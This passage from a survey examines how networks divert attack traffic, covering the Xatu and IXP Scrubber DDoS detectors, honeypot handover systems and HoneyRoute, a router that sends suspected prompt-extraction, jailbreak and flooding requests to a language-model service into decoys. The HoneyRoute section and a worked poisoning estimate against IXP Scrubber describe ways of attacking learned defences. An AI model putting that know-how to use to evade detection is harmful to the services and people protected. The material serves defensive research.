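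Most features in the CIC datasets, such as total duration and total bytes, describe a complete flow. According to Engelen and colleagues, CICFlowMeter closes a flow at the first FIN packet or after 120 seconds. If a connection ends normally, the classifier reaches its verdict too late to divert any of the traffic, even if XGBoost computes it in a microsecond. If the flow continues, the verdict comes after two minutes, by which time a sender at one gigabit per second has delivered 15 gigabytes. A test that reports 99% accuracy on finished flows does not account for this delay.

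Detectors can instead decide from the first few packets. The password-guessing attempt from the earlier example took 22 packets and 1.9 seconds. If the packets were evenly spaced, a detector that decided after the eighth would do so at about 0.6 seconds, with two thirds of the flow still to come. But the first three packets of a TCP connection are the same opening exchange for honest and malicious senders, so such a detector has little evidence to use. Packet-by-packet detectors such as Kitsune have no fixed cut-off and can raise an alarm at any point in a flow. They still need enough packets for the running statistics to move away from normal, and a short attack may end before that happens.

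Liu and Patras instead classify sequences of flows, because a single flow is often not enough to identify an attack. One quick web request looks the same whether a person or a flooding tool sent it. Their system collects successive flows between the same two machines until it reaches a set number or a time limit, then classifies them together. It does not try to stop the flows in that sequence. Automated attacks usually begin with scanning and password guessing, so if the detector recognises these early stages, the defender can block or divert the connections that follow.

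## Diverting denial-of-service traffic: studies on operators' own networks

Public datasets cannot show how a detector would perform on the network that installs it, or what harm its mistakes would do there. Two 2022 studies of flood detection come closer to showing this. Xatu uses flow records from a large internet service provider, and IXP Scrubber uses traffic samples from five internet exchange points, where networks connect to exchange traffic. In both studies, the researchers worked out what their detector would have done with real traffic, but they did not let it divert or drop any.

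### The price of diverting too late or too early

A provider that protects its customers against floods usually runs a commercial detector on its flow records. When the volume of traffic to an address stays above a threshold for long enough, the detector raises an alert with a coarse signature, such as "UDP traffic from port 53 to this address", and the provider sends all matching traffic to a scrubbing centre. The flood reaches its target until the provider diverts it. A lower threshold would let the provider react sooner, but it would also send more bursts of ordinary traffic to scrubbing, which costs money.

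Xu, Ramanathan and colleagues (2022), in *Xatu*, put numbers on both errors. Let *A* be the anomalous traffic, meaning all traffic that matches the signature from the moment it starts to rise abnormally until the attack ends. Let *B* be the part of *A* that reaches the scrubbing centre, and *C* the extraneous traffic that the provider diverts before an attack begins or when there is none. Then

mitigation effectiveness = *B* / *A*

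scrubbing overhead = *C* / *A*

For a flood at a constant rate, effectiveness equals 1 − *T*/*d*, the share derived in the previous section for a delay *T* and a duration *d*. If the provider diverts a 20-minute flood after 6 minutes, effectiveness is therefore 70%, with no overhead. If the provider instead starts diverting 3 minutes before the flood, and the customer's ordinary traffic of the same type runs at a tenth of the flood's rate, effectiveness is 100% and overhead is 3 × 0.1 / 20 = 1.5%. If the 20-minute flood climbs steadily to its full rate during a 6-minute delay, effectiveness is 14/17, or 82%.

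The provider in the study ran a detector from the company NetScout, which raised more than 10,000 alerts in 100 days. Nearly 74% of the attacks lasted less than 20 minutes, and the alerts caught only about half of the traffic in attacks shorter than 5 minutes. Xu and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every alert had come earlier by a fixed amount, although operators can't do this in practice because they don't know in advance when an alert will come. With alerts 3 minutes earlier, average effectiveness would have been 74.8% and overhead 1.2%. With alerts 15 minutes earlier, effectiveness would have reached 100%, but the scrubbing centre would have handled 8 to 12% more traffic than necessary.

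### How Xatu looks for preparation

Xatu tries to supply that warning. It runs alongside the existing detector, uses the same sampled flow records, and raises its own alerts earlier. Its inputs include the volume of traffic to each customer, broken down by protocol, port and country, and five "auxiliary signals" about who is sending the traffic and what has happened before.

Three of these signals measure traffic from suspicious senders: addresses on 151 public blocklists, addresses that took part in earlier attacks on the same customer, and obviously forged addresses. The other two describe the customer's past attacks and the overlap between groups of attackers that hit different customers. In half of the attacks, more than 67.5% of the sources had attacked the same customer before. Successive attacks on the same customer were of the same type 97.9% of the time.

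Each signal alone is a weak predictor of an attack. When traffic arrived from blocklisted addresses, no attack followed within 10 days in 95.5% of cases. The figure was 86.3% for previous attackers and 82.8% for forged addresses. A rule that diverted traffic whenever a known attacker sent something would therefore usually divert traffic when no attack was coming, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to combine the signals with one another and with traffic volume.

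The model uses long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a summary of the earlier steps. Ten days of minute-by-minute data make a sequence of 14,400 steps, and LSTMs become less accurate on sequences that long. Xatu therefore feeds the data to three separate LSTMs, at resolutions of one minute, ten minutes and one hour. A final layer combines their outputs into a hazard rate λ for each minute, which measures how likely an attack is to begin in that minute if none has begun yet.

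Xatu does not raise an alert on a single minute's hazard. It borrows a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that models how long it takes until an event such as a death or a machine failure. The probability that no attack has begun by minute *t* is

*S*ₜ = e^−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₜ)

and Xatu raises an alert when *S*ₜ falls below a threshold. If the hazard is 0.02 for ten minutes, *S* falls only to 0.82. Two further minutes at a hazard of 0.5 bring it down to 0.30. Because the sum never shrinks, one quiet minute does not cancel the evidence from the minutes before it.

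Training minimises −ln(1 − *S*ₜ) for a recording that contains an attack, where *t* is the time of the labelled detection, and −ln *S*ₜ for a recording without one, where *t* is the end of the recording. Xatu alerts early because, in a recording with an attack, the loss depends only on the total hazard up to the labelled time, so raising the hazard several minutes sooner adds no loss. In a recording without an attack, hazard at any time increases the loss. An ordinary classifier with one label per minute would learn to reproduce the existing detector's delay. After training, Xu and colleagues set the threshold on separate data to divert as much attack traffic as possible while keeping the overhead of 75% of customers below a chosen limit, such as 0.1%.

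### Results on one provider's traffic

The data were 18.5 terabytes of sampled flow records from April to August 2019. The provider had more than 1,000 customer networks on several continents. Xu and colleagues used the first 50 days for training, the next 20 for choosing thresholds and the last 30 for testing. They discarded the first 10 test days, while the system settled. Splitting by date avoids the leakage from shuffling flows described in the previous section.

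Median effectiveness rose from 62.6% with NetScout to 90.2% with Xatu. This is a gain of 27.6 percentage points, or 44.1% in relative terms, which the abstract reports as "44.1% additional anomalous traffic". The median alert came 9.5 minutes earlier, and the extra diverted traffic was 0.1% of the anomalous traffic. A random forest with the same inputs also beat NetScout, but its median effectiveness was 8.7 to 24.7% below Xatu's, depending on the overhead limit.

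Xatu raised an alert one minute after a UDP flood against one customer began, and NetScout did so after 14 minutes. About 22 hours before the flood, the customer had received a burst of traffic from 205 addresses that had attacked it four days earlier, and this burst contributed strongly to Xatu's output.

For UDP floods, however, most of the gain came from a better model of traffic volume, which needs no blocklists or attack history. NetScout's median effectiveness on these floods was 75.2%, while Xatu reached 96.9% without auxiliary signals and between 99.1% and 99.5% with them. The signals made more difference among the hardest tenth of UDP floods, where they raised effectiveness from 68.2% to as much as 75.1%. For TCP attacks, Xu and colleagues report that blocklists and previous attackers were the most useful signals.

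All these figures depend on NetScout, because its alerts supplied the labels for training, setting the threshold and testing. If Xatu caught an attack that NetScout missed, the test counted it as a false positive. Xu and colleagues inspected Xatu's false positives by hand and judged that 71% were probably real attacks, which suggests that the measured false positive rate of 4.8% is too high. But they report no inspection of the cases that both systems flagged, and some of those may have been harmless bursts that Xatu learned from NetScout to flag. Attacks that neither system noticed do not appear in the results.

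Xu and colleagues also used NetScout's signatures to find where each attack starts. For every alert, they took the traffic that matched the signature and searched backwards for the onset with CUSUM, which adds up how far each measurement exceeds the previous hour's average plus a margin, resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, and marks the onset when the sum passes a limit. They set the margin low, at half or one standard deviation, and acknowledge that the same setting would cause many false alarms in normal traffic. An early onset makes *A* larger and so lowers the effectiveness of any detector that waits for clear evidence. Some of the traffic counted as missed by NetScout may have been ordinary variation just before an attack.

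Effectiveness also measures traffic rather than harm to customers. Three quarters of the attacks peaked below 21 megabits per second, less than many home connections can carry. Xatu's earlier alerts may have spared some customers an outage and made no noticeable difference to others, but the flow records don't show which.

### Attackers who change the flood

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of disguising the start of an attack, using UDP floods. They first removed part of the attack traffic from the minutes before NetScout's alert, along with the history of the sources they removed. With its auxiliary signals, Xatu kept a median effectiveness of 100% and a median delay of zero. Without them, the median delay rose to between 2 and 6 minutes. Even with the signals, the slowest tenth of detections were 6 to 11 minutes late.

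The second test used floods that ramped up more slowly or more suddenly. Xatu's median delay again stayed around zero. The version without auxiliary signals had a median effectiveness of only 63.9% for the slowest ramp and 78.4% for a faster one. The signals helped here because a slow ramp hides the rise in volume but not the senders' identity.

In these tests, the researchers altered recorded attacks in ways they had chosen beforehand. The remaining sources still had their records of earlier attacks, so the auxiliary signals partly survived. An adaptive attacker would instead send trial floods, watch when the provider diverts them, and look for a pattern that delays the diversion.

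Xu and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could evade Xatu by always using new sources and launching attacks of random types, at random times, on random customers. They think this unlikely because new sources cost money and attacks on random customers serve no purpose. That reasoning fits gangs that repeatedly extort the same companies, but an attacker doesn't need to meet all of these conditions. Someone who wants to flood one particular company once needs new sources but has no reason to choose targets at random, and that company may have no attack history anyway.

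In Xu and colleagues' evaluation of Xatu, about 65% of the customers had suffered no attack during training, and the model still gave them a median head start of 9 minutes. It therefore does not need an attack history for each victim. However, the attackers of those customers may have used sources with bad records, so the result is little evidence of how Xatu would handle a flood from machines that nobody has seen before.

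### Learning from other networks' blackholing requests

Xatu needs a commercial detector to label its data. *IXP Scrubber* (Wichtlhuber, Strehle and colleagues, 2022) gets its labels from blackholing instead. A network that requests blackholing for one of its addresses marks the traffic to that address as unwanted, and loses any legitimate traffic dropped along with it. Most of the researchers work for DE-CIX, an operator of internet exchanges, where an average of 2,580 such requests were active at a time in 2021.

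The method works only because some networks ignore the requests. Suppose network A, under attack, asks the other members of the exchange to drop traffic to one address. Network B complies and drops its share of the attack traffic. Network C's routers do not accept such requests, so its share still crosses the exchange, where the operator can sample it.

*United We Stand*, by Wagner, Kopp and colleagues, describes an earlier DE-CIX system in which exchanges used traffic thresholds to detect floods together. According to Wichtlhuber and colleagues, the thresholds gave few false alarms but missed low-volume attacks. A learned detector might find those too if the labels are good enough, but some of the blackholed traffic is harmless. To estimate how much, Wichtlhuber and colleagues looked at ports that attackers commonly abuse, such as port 123, which the time service NTP uses. Over 87.5% of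 the blackholed traffic came from such ports, compared with about 7.5% of other traffic, so by this measure at most an eighth of the blackholed traffic was benign.

Blackholed traffic never exceeded 0.8% of the total at any of the five exchanges, so a model trained on the raw traffic could score well by classifying every flow as benign. For each minute, the researchers kept all the blackholed flows and sampled an equal number of other flows, spread over a similar number of target addresses. This discarded at least 99.6% of the data and left a training set that was about half attack traffic.

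IXP Scrubber then works in two steps. It first mines the flows for association rules, which link properties that often occur together. One rule might be that flows with protocol UDP and source port 123 usually go to a blackholed address. A rule's confidence is the share of matching flows for which it holds, and its support is the share of all flows that match. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.8 produced 7,859 rules. The researchers kept only those that predict blackholing. When one rule's conditions were contained in another's, they deleted the broader rule unless its confidence or support was clearly higher. This left 367 rules.

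Network staff can accept or reject each rule on a screen. In a trial, two operators and three of the paper's researchers took an average of 6.6 minutes to review 38 rules. The rules they accepted would have dropped 76.7% of test attack traffic and 0.43% of benign traffic.

The second step decides whether an address is under attack. For every target and minute, IXP Scrubber lists the top five source addresses, source ports, destination ports, sending routers and protocols, ranked by bytes, by packets and by mean packet size. These rankings give 150 features. Many of them are names rather than quantities, and port 123 is not "less" than port 443 in any useful sense, so the system replaces each value *x* with its weight of evidence:

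WoE(*x*) = ln( *P*(*x* | blackholed) / *P*(*x* | not blackholed) )

If port 123 accounts for 20% of the blackholed cases and 0.5% of the others, its weight is ln 40, or about 3.7. A port that accounts for 2% of the blackholed cases and 40% of the others gets ln 0.05, or about −3.0. A value the system has never seen gets a neutral weight of 0. A classifier uses these weights and the traffic volumes to decide whether a target is under attack. If it finds an attack, the exchange can filter the flows with the rules from the first step, which spares much of the target's ordinary traffic.

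### Testing the labels against real attacks

A high score on blackholed traffic shows that a classifier can predict which addresses their owners will blackhole. To check whether it also recognises attacks, Wichtlhuber and colleagues used recordings of floods that one exchange had ordered against its own machines from DDoS-for-hire services, mixed with benign traffic from the same period. The attacks came from the cheapest package, at 15 dollars, which limited them to less than 7 gigabits per second and 5 minutes.

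The scores below are F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall, because wrongly dropping a customer's traffic does more harm than missing an attack.

| Classifier | Blackholing data | Ordered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Neural network | 0.985 | 0.631 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.978 | 0.963 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.978 | 0.425 |
| Decision tree | 0.965 | 0.954 |
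| Mined rules alone | – | 0.917 |
| Random guessing | 0.511 | 0.530 |

The neural network scored only 0.004 below XGBoost on the blackholing data, but it was barely better than guessing on the ordered attacks. Wichtlhuber and colleagues describe performance on the two datasets as comparable, which is true of XGBoost, the decision tree and the support vector machine. An exchange that had only blackholing labels could not have known that the neural network was a bad choice. The mined rules, which staff can read and edit, did much better than the neural network.

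Even the good results on the ordered attacks come from an easy case. Cheap attack services typically use reflection attacks, which bounce traffic off misconfigured servers, and they abuse the same few protocols that dominate the blackholing data. The test provides little evidence about floods that imitate ordinary web requests, and Wichtlhuber and colleagues limit their claims mainly to reflection attacks.

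The balanced test set also makes false alarms look rarer, relative to real attacks, than they would be on a live exchange. XGBoost's false positive rate was 1.2% and its detection rate 98.8%. If one in 1,000 targets on the exchange were under attack in a given minute, there would be about 12 false alarms for each real one. The ratio depends on that assumption, and it could also differ on live traffic because the benign targets in the test were unusually busy, chosen to match the attacked targets. But the base-rate problem remains even when attacks are large, because an exchange has to classify all the addresses it serves, not only the flooded ones.

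### Keeping the model up to date

Models go out of date as traffic changes and attackers bounce floods off different servers. A model that Wichtlhuber and colleagues trained on one day of traffic soon fell below a score of 0.90, while one trained on a month stayed above 0.90 for the rest of the period. Retraining every day on the past month worked best, with median scores of 0.993 at an exchange in the United States and 0.978 at the largest exchange, in central Europe. Scores with this approach never fell below 0.95.

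Moving a complete model from one exchange to another often worsened its performance, as it did for the detectors in the previous section. The main cause was that each exchange sees different attacking addresses. When the researchers moved only the classifier and let each exchange compute its own weights of evidence, scores rose above 0.98, except between the smallest exchanges. The local weights identified suspicious sources, and the classifier had learned how to treat them. The receiving exchange still needs its own blackholing data to compute the weights, so this method doesn't solve the problem of an operator with no labelled attacks.

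The two-year recording from an exchange in southern Europe shows how IXP Scrubber learns to detect new types of flood. As members began to blackhole attacks that used the protocols SNMP and SSDP and the caching software memcached, the weights of the corresponding ports rose, and detection scores then rose too. IXP Scrubber can learn a new type of flood only after some victims have noticed an attack and asked for help, so it doesn't help the earliest victims.

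An exchange that switched the filtering on might lose some of its labels, because members have less reason to ask for a blackhole against a flood the exchange has already filtered. Wichtlhuber and colleagues ran their prototype without filtering, so their measurements of drift do not include this effect.

### Would poisoning cost too much?

A dishonest member could poison a system that learns from members' requests. Wichtlhuber and colleagues discuss this risk in an appendix that was not peer-reviewed. They consider one attacker who tries to hide floods by giving a suspicious port a harmless weight, and another who tries to cause false alarms by giving a harmless port a suspicious weight. Both would have to rent connections at the exchange and send traffic to their own addresses, and the second would also have to blackhole those addresses. They argue that to make web traffic look suspicious,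 the attacker would have to send as much of it into the blackhole as crosses the exchange outside it, which at a large exchange means several terabits per second for a long time.

The formula for the weight of evidence does not support this figure. It compares the share of web traffic among the blackholed cases with its share among the others, so an attacker needs a large share of only the blackholed traffic. In 90% of minutes, that traffic was less than 0.1% of the total. At an exchange carrying 10 terabits per second, the attacker would then be competing with less than 10 gigabits per second.

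The attack may be easier still. IXP Scrubber turns its flows into one record per target and minute, which gave 1.2 million records across all five exchanges, of which roughly 600,000 would be blackholed. An attacker who blackholes 256 addresses and sends each a little web traffic every minute would add 256 × 1,440 = 368,640 records a day. Suppose that web traffic appears in 5% of the genuine blackholed records and 40% of the others, which gives it a weight of about −2.1. If the system computes the weights from these records, as the order of its steps implies, one day of poisoning raises the share among blackholed records to 41% and the weight to about zero. If the exchange samples one packet in 10,000, roughly 100 megabits per second of small packets would be enough for nearly all the addresses to appear in the sample each minute.

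This calculation makes poisoning look like much less effort than the appendix does, but it still wouldn't be easy. The attacker needs an account with the exchange or one of its members, and staff might notice 256 permanent blackholes, which would be a tenth of DE-CIX's usual number. Operators can also set the weight of web traffic by hand, as proposed in the paper. A weight of zero only removes a sign that traffic is harmless, so to get the classifier to flag someone else's website, the attacker would probably need to imitate that site's traffic in other features too.

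The paper's argument is much stronger when the attacker wants to hide floods. To make port 123 look harmless, the attacker must raise its share of the traffic that is not blackholed, and there is about a thousand times more of that than of blackholed traffic. The exchange also draws its benign sample from so many targets that a few hundred addresses would rarely appear in it.

Fixed weights give less protection when the attacker forges source addresses. Without renting a connection, an attacker can send a flood that appears to come from an innocent server, and that server gets a bad weight if the target's owner then blackholes the target. Wichtlhuber and colleagues consider this the most likely attack. They respond that forged addresses are already common in floods and that the classifier also uses ports and volumes, but they did not run a poisoning experiment to see how much those other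 features compensate.

### Shorter floods and wider targets

Few researchers have been able to repeat studies of this kind. According to *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024), only the network's owner, or the company that protects it, can see the attack traffic on the way to its target. *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) still finds little research on using learned detectors in providers' defences, and criticizes papers with high detection scores for routinely leaving out delay, memory use and throughput.

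Delay has become more important as floods get shorter. Short attacks were common well before Xatu. In 21 months at a hub for research networks in the south-eastern United States, *IXmon* (2020) detected more than 900 reflection attacks, most of them only minutes long. The largest floods can now end before a router reports them. Cloudflare, a protection company, measured one at 22.2 terabits per second that lasted 40 seconds, according to CircleID's *Hyper-Volumetric DDoS Attack Sets New Benchmark at 22.2 Tbps*. Xatu's provider exported its flow records at one-minute intervals, so a system like Xatu could have diverted that flood only by predicting it. *FlowSentry* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2025) singles out this delay as an inherent weakness of detection from flow records.

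*DDoS Detection at the Scale of One Hundred Tbps* (Xiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses traffic volume. Exchange operators now offer automated detection as a product, and both NL-ix and 1-IX EU advertise it to their members.

Much of the recent research concerns carpet bombing, in which the attacker spreads a flood over many addresses of the same network. If each of 256 addresses receives 20 megabits per second, a detector with a threshold of 100 megabits per second per address raises no alarm, while the network's access link has to carry about 5 gigabits per second. Diverting a single address is useless against such a flood. *DoLLM* (2024) reports that providers instead divert whole address ranges, which sends the ordinary traffic of every customer in the range to the scrubbing centre. This is effective but adds a great deal of overhead.

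*DoLLM* proposes using a language model to identify individual attack flows so that the provider can divert less traffic. Under the plan, drawn up for one of a country's three largest providers, routers sample one packet in 4,000 and report every minute. At that rate, a flow of 100 packets has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in the sample. The plan also trains the model on the provider's real traffic as the benign class and on laboratory flows as the attack class. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising where a flow was recorded, as with the time-to-live counter in UNSW-NB15.

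*NetRadar* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes a researcher from the Chinese internet company Tencent, combines traffic measurements at the network's gateway with measurements from the servers behind it. The server measurements can reveal attacks whose requests look ordinary in both content and volume. The method assumes that the attacked servers report to the detector, but in many networks some addresses belong to customers' machines or are unused.

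Naït-Abdesselam, Lahlou and colleagues (2026) turn this assumption into a measure in *Prefix Visibility Ratio*. The ratio is |*A* ∩ *O*| / |*A*|, where *A* is now the set of attacked addresses and *O* is the set of addresses that report detailed data. If an attacker floods 200 addresses and 10 of them report, the ratio is 5%, even if the defender monitors most of the machines in use. The attacker can lower the ratio by attacking other addresses instead, even if the defender changes nothing.

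VANTA estimates the ratio during the attack and relies more on gateway measurements when the ratio is low. Over 2,160 runs, it had a recall of 93.5% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. In a separate comparison limited to cases where at most a tenth of the attacked addresses reported, recall was still 92.4%. All of these runs took place in Mininet, a program that emulates a network on a computer, so they count as laboratory tests. Providers studying real networks could usefully report the ratio alongside effectiveness and overhead.

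### Diversion as outsiders see it

Researchers without access to a provider's traffic can study diversion using public archives of routing announcements. APNIC Blog's *A first look at the adoption of BGP-based DDoS scrubbing services* (2025) reports on a five-year study of five large scrubbing companies. The researchers checked their interpretation of the routing data with operators of four scrubbing services.

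A follow-up, APNIC Blog's *Detecting and characterizing DDoS scrubbing from global BGP routing* (2026), counts an address range as permanently protected if its traffic passed through a scrubbing company throughout May 2025. Akamai had 5,861 such ranges and Cloudflare 2,876. On RIPE Labs, a site run by Europe's internet address registry, Khadka describes one form of on-demand diversion, which was much rarer. Cloudflare switched it on for 2 to 16 ranges a day.

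Customers with permanent diversion accept the delay and cost of sending all their traffic through the scrubbing company, so they do not need a detector to decide when to divert. Their traffic is classified during filtering inside the centre instead. For other customers, the routing data do not show what triggered a diversion, so these studies cannot measure whether learned detectors divert sooner than thresholds do. Attackers can consult the same routing archives. The archive used in the May 2025 study collects routing changes every five minutes, so a prober who spaces trial floods more than five minutes apart could tell which of them caused the target to divert.

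## Diverting intruders to decoys: experiments and trial deployments

A decoy is useful only while the sender does not notice the diversion, whereas anyone who watches routing data can see a network move behind a scrubbing centre. An intruder who believes the attack is working carries on, and the defender can watch the tools and commands they use. The defender can also train the detector on the recorded sessions, because a decoy's visitors are supposed to be attackers.

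*Enabling an Anatomic View to Investigate Honeypot Systems* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2017) sorts decoys by how much an attacker can do with them. A low-interaction decoy such as Honeyd, which can pose as many machines at once, imitates the network behaviour of an operating system. A medium-interaction decoy such as Dionaea imitates particular vulnerable services and sends false replies to requests. A high-interaction decoy is a real system that an intruder can take over completely. It reveals the most and costs the most to run, and it needs controls on outgoing traffic because the intruder may use it to attack others. Hybrid systems put many cheap decoys in front of a few real systems and move a connection to a real system once it looks interesting.

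### Handing over a live connection

Moving a TCP connection to another machine is difficult because each end numbers the bytes it sends, starting from a random number, and confirms the numbers it has received. A real system that took over from a simple decoy would start from a different number, and the attacker's computer would reject its packets. The new machine's address can also reveal the move, because an intruder who breaks in can list the network settings with one command and see whether the address differs from the one they attacked.

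*HoneyDOC* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2019) solves both problems with software-defined networking, in which a central program, the controller, tells switches how to forward packets. Its Decoy module runs the decoys, its Captor module records, filters and analyses the attack traffic, and its Orchestrator coordinates the two. Decoys that may share a connection have the same network addresses, which would normally cause a conflict, so the switch tells them apart by the port each one uses.

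A front end, either the controller or a simple decoy, first completes the opening exchange with the attacker. When the attacker sends the first packet with content, the controller holds it and passes a copy to Snort, a signature-based NIDS. Depending on which Snort rule matches, the controller drops the connection or sends it to a medium- or high-interaction decoy. To hand over the connection, the controller replays the attacker's opening packets to the chosen decoy, delivers the held packet, and installs a rule on a switch to correct the sequence numbers. If the front end started at 1,000 and the new decoy starts at 5,000, the switch subtracts 4,000 from the sequence number of every packet the decoy sends and adds 4,000 to the acknowledgment numbers in the attacker's replies. The controller discards anything the old front end still tries to send.

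After the handover, packets no longer pass through the controller, and Snort does not inspect the rest of the connection. The decision therefore depends only on addresses, ports and one packet of content. A learned detector could replace Snort only if it could judge a connection that early. Waiting longer makes the handover harder, because the controller would have to replay more of the conversation, and in an encrypted session the new decoy would lack the keys. A detector that needs a whole flow can still be used to divert the sender's next connection.

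Fan and colleagues measured the handover delay by opening ten e-mail connections per second and timing the arrival of the first content packet at the decoy. The delay was close to that of plain forwarding with the controller as front end, but much longer with a virtual machine or with Honeybrid, an earlier handover system. But the controller only imitates open ports, so a scanning tool cannot identify the operating system. Fan and colleagues recommend the controller for automated attacks and the virtual machine for human attackers, who look more closely, though a careful human could notice the virtual machine's longer delay.

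The researchers then put decoys on a low-security network at the Technical University of Madrid and registered the addresses so that attackers could find them. The decoys recorded 28,099 incidents, of which 169, or 0.6%, hit a vulnerability that Dionaea imitates. Most of the 169 were on the file-transfer port. When the researchers replayed the attacks with a filter that admitted only the ports with hits, the daily count fell from several hundred to several. They had chosen the ports using those same attacks, so the result shows that the filter works but not that an operator could choose the right ports in advance.

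The university's security requirements limited live traffic to medium-interaction decoys. Fan and colleagues demonstrated the value of a high-interaction decoy, which runs a real system, by launching their own attack. It failed against the medium-interaction decoy and left only a connection request in the log. On the high-interaction decoy, they gained full control and could recover traces of the break-in from memory. The trial did not measure how many outside attackers would notice a handover to a real system, because none went through one.

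### Patched servers that play along

In *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection*, Araujo, Ayoade and colleagues put the diversion inside the web server. Their example is a buffer overflow, in which an attacker makes a program read or write past the end of a block of memory. An ordinary patch adds a check and ends the connection if the check fails. A honey-patch keeps the check but, if it fails, moves the session to an isolated copy of the server that runs the unpatched software, where the attack succeeds. Legitimate users rarely fail such a check, so this trigger should divert far fewer of them than a classifier's score would. The check also runs after the server has decrypted the traffic.

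The isolated copies wait in a pool. Each copy holds one attacker until the attacker leaves, the connection times out or the copy crashes. Software then extracts the recording of that session, labels it "attack", stores it elsewhere and resets the copy, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Araujo and colleagues argue that ordinary decoys provide poor training data for detectors because they offer no real service and attract mostly attackers who cannot recognise them. Honey-patched servers also record what happens after the break-in. If an attacker uses a known hole to install an unknown program, the detector can learn to recognise that program and catch it later when someone installs it through an unpatched hole.

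The researchers trained support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. One used the sizes, timing and direction of packets, and the other used the sequence of requests that programs made to the operating system. When the two disagreed, the system used the more confident prediction. The data came from automated browsers that shopped and wrote blog posts, and from scripts that exploited eight known vulnerabilities in 16 ways.

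Classifiers trained on decoy sessions and tested on ordinary unpatched servers detected 92.76% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. The best anomaly detector caught 84.77%, with a false positive rate of 0.52%. A more informative comparison was with the same classifiers trained on servers with ordinary patches. They did badly because such a patch stops an attack at the first step, leaving only a failed attempt to learn from. However, the training and test attacks came from the same 16 classes, so the experiment mainly shows that what classifiers learn from decoys carries over to real servers.

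Araujo and colleagues say they did not use live attackers because nobody can tell whether an anonymous attacker was deceived or just "playing along", and a sound conclusion would need hundreds or thousands of separate attackers. Recorded datasets don't help either, because the attackers in them cannot react to a decoy. Ayoade, Araujo and colleagues therefore extended the traffic generator in *Automating Cyberdeception Evaluation with Deep Learning* (2020). It produced 42 gigabytes of data over three weeks, including 22 types of attack that went on to download tools, scan the network and steal password files. The detector, DeepDig, caught 93.63% of the attacks.

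The generator is supposed to adapt its traffic to the defender's responses. In the tests Ayoade and colleagues report, the adaptation consists of three published methods for disguising packet sizes.

| Attack traffic | Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms, if 1% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 93.63% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Every packet padded to the maximum size | 75.84% | 0.96% | 44% |
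| Sizes drawn at random from benign traffic | 82.78% | 6.02% | 12% |
| Sizes matched to benign traffic with the least padding | 79.29% | 6.17% | 11% |

(The last column follows from the formula in the first section. The 1% share is the researchers' own assumption.)

DeepDig detected fewer attacks when they were disguised, but the false alarms matter more. When the attacks in the training set resemble benign traffic, the classifier flags benign traffic too. In each row, the classifier had trained on attacks with the same disguise it faced in the test, so the figures apply to a defender whose decoys have already caught the disguised attacks. An attacker who used a new disguise, or changed it after seeing a response, would be a harder test.

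The 0.01% false alarm rate is also less reliable than it looks. The test had at most 3,400 sessions, so a single false alarm would already make the rate about 0.03%, and the reported figure can only be an average over several runs with almost no false alarms. Even if the true rate were 0.01%, most alarms would be false if attacks were as rare as in the first section's example.

Ayoade and colleagues also tested attack types missing from the training data. The best detector for packet features recognised 84.73% of them as new, with 0.01% false positives, and the best for operating-system requests recognised 89.67%, with 2.95% false positives. Someone still has to label each new type, at least partly by hand.

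### Suspect requests to a language model

*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) applies diversion to services that answer requests with a large language model. Attackers try to extract the service's hidden instructions, trick the model into harmful answers (a "jailbreak") or exhaust it with long requests. A router in front of the service scores the text of each request and sends suspicious ones to a decoy model.

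The router uses a small language model, with 0.8 billion parameters and fixed weights, to turn each request into a list of numbers. Seven tiny classifiers, one per type of attack, each compute a score from the list. If any score reaches its classifier's threshold, the router diverts the request to a decoy. Adding a type of attack means training one more tiny classifier, which takes minutes. One decoy sends prepared replies and needs no model, while the other is a model of the same family as the real one.

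On 103 test requests, 61 of them malicious, the router caught 91.8% of the attacks, and 90.3% of the requests it flagged were malicious. It added 38 milliseconds. A much larger guard model made no mistakes but took 14.8 seconds per request. Jin also reports that the router can catch 95% of attacks with no false alarms, which does not fit the other figures. The router flagged six benign requests when it caught 91.8% of attacks, and a threshold loose enough to catch 95% should flag at least as many. The two results may come from different ways of combining the seven scores.

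| Benign requests | Number diverted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 42 in the main test | 6 | 14% |
| About 500 in a larger test | About 129 | 25% |
| 30 questions about defensive security | 9 | 30% |
| The same 30, after a correction | 1 | 3% |
| 100 production requests during a flood | 7 | 7% |

(The first two rows follow from the precision and recall that Jin reports.)

People who ask how to protect their own systems use the same words as people who attack systems. Jin trained an extra classifier on 37 new defensive questions and 40 attacks, and let it overrule the router when the router's score was only slightly above the threshold. This cut false diversions from nine in 30 to one in 30. With only 30 test questions, the true rate could be as high as 17%. Many errors in the larger test came from benign technical questions in Chinese.

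The real traffic consisted of 710 requests from a production service, 645 of which another language model labelled benign. In a sample of 300 benign requests, 22% scored above 0.7. Yet the flood test diverted only 7 of 100 benign requests at a lower threshold of 0.5, and Jin does not explain the discrepancy. The router diverted all 150 flooding requests in that test, and the real model processed 97.8% less text. Two of the three kinds of flood contained known attack prompts and the third was filler text, so the result is weak evidence of how the router would handle a flood of ordinary-looking questions.

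Attacks are harder to detect in longer conversations because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks bad alone. In a synthetic test, judging each message separately caught all 14 such attacks but also flagged 73% of the benign conversations. Scores rose from message to message in attacks but stayed flat in benign conversations, so Jin added a rule based on the trend. On conversations set aside for testing, the combined rule caught all 35 attacks and flagged 2 of 25 benign conversations.

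Jin also retrains the router, in principle on data the decoys collect. Accuracy did not change over three daily versions. The only improvement came from the correction for security questions, which used fresh benign questions instead of trapped attacks. No one has yet tested whether data from attackers caught in the decoy helps this router catch later ones.

### What a score of 99.88% can show

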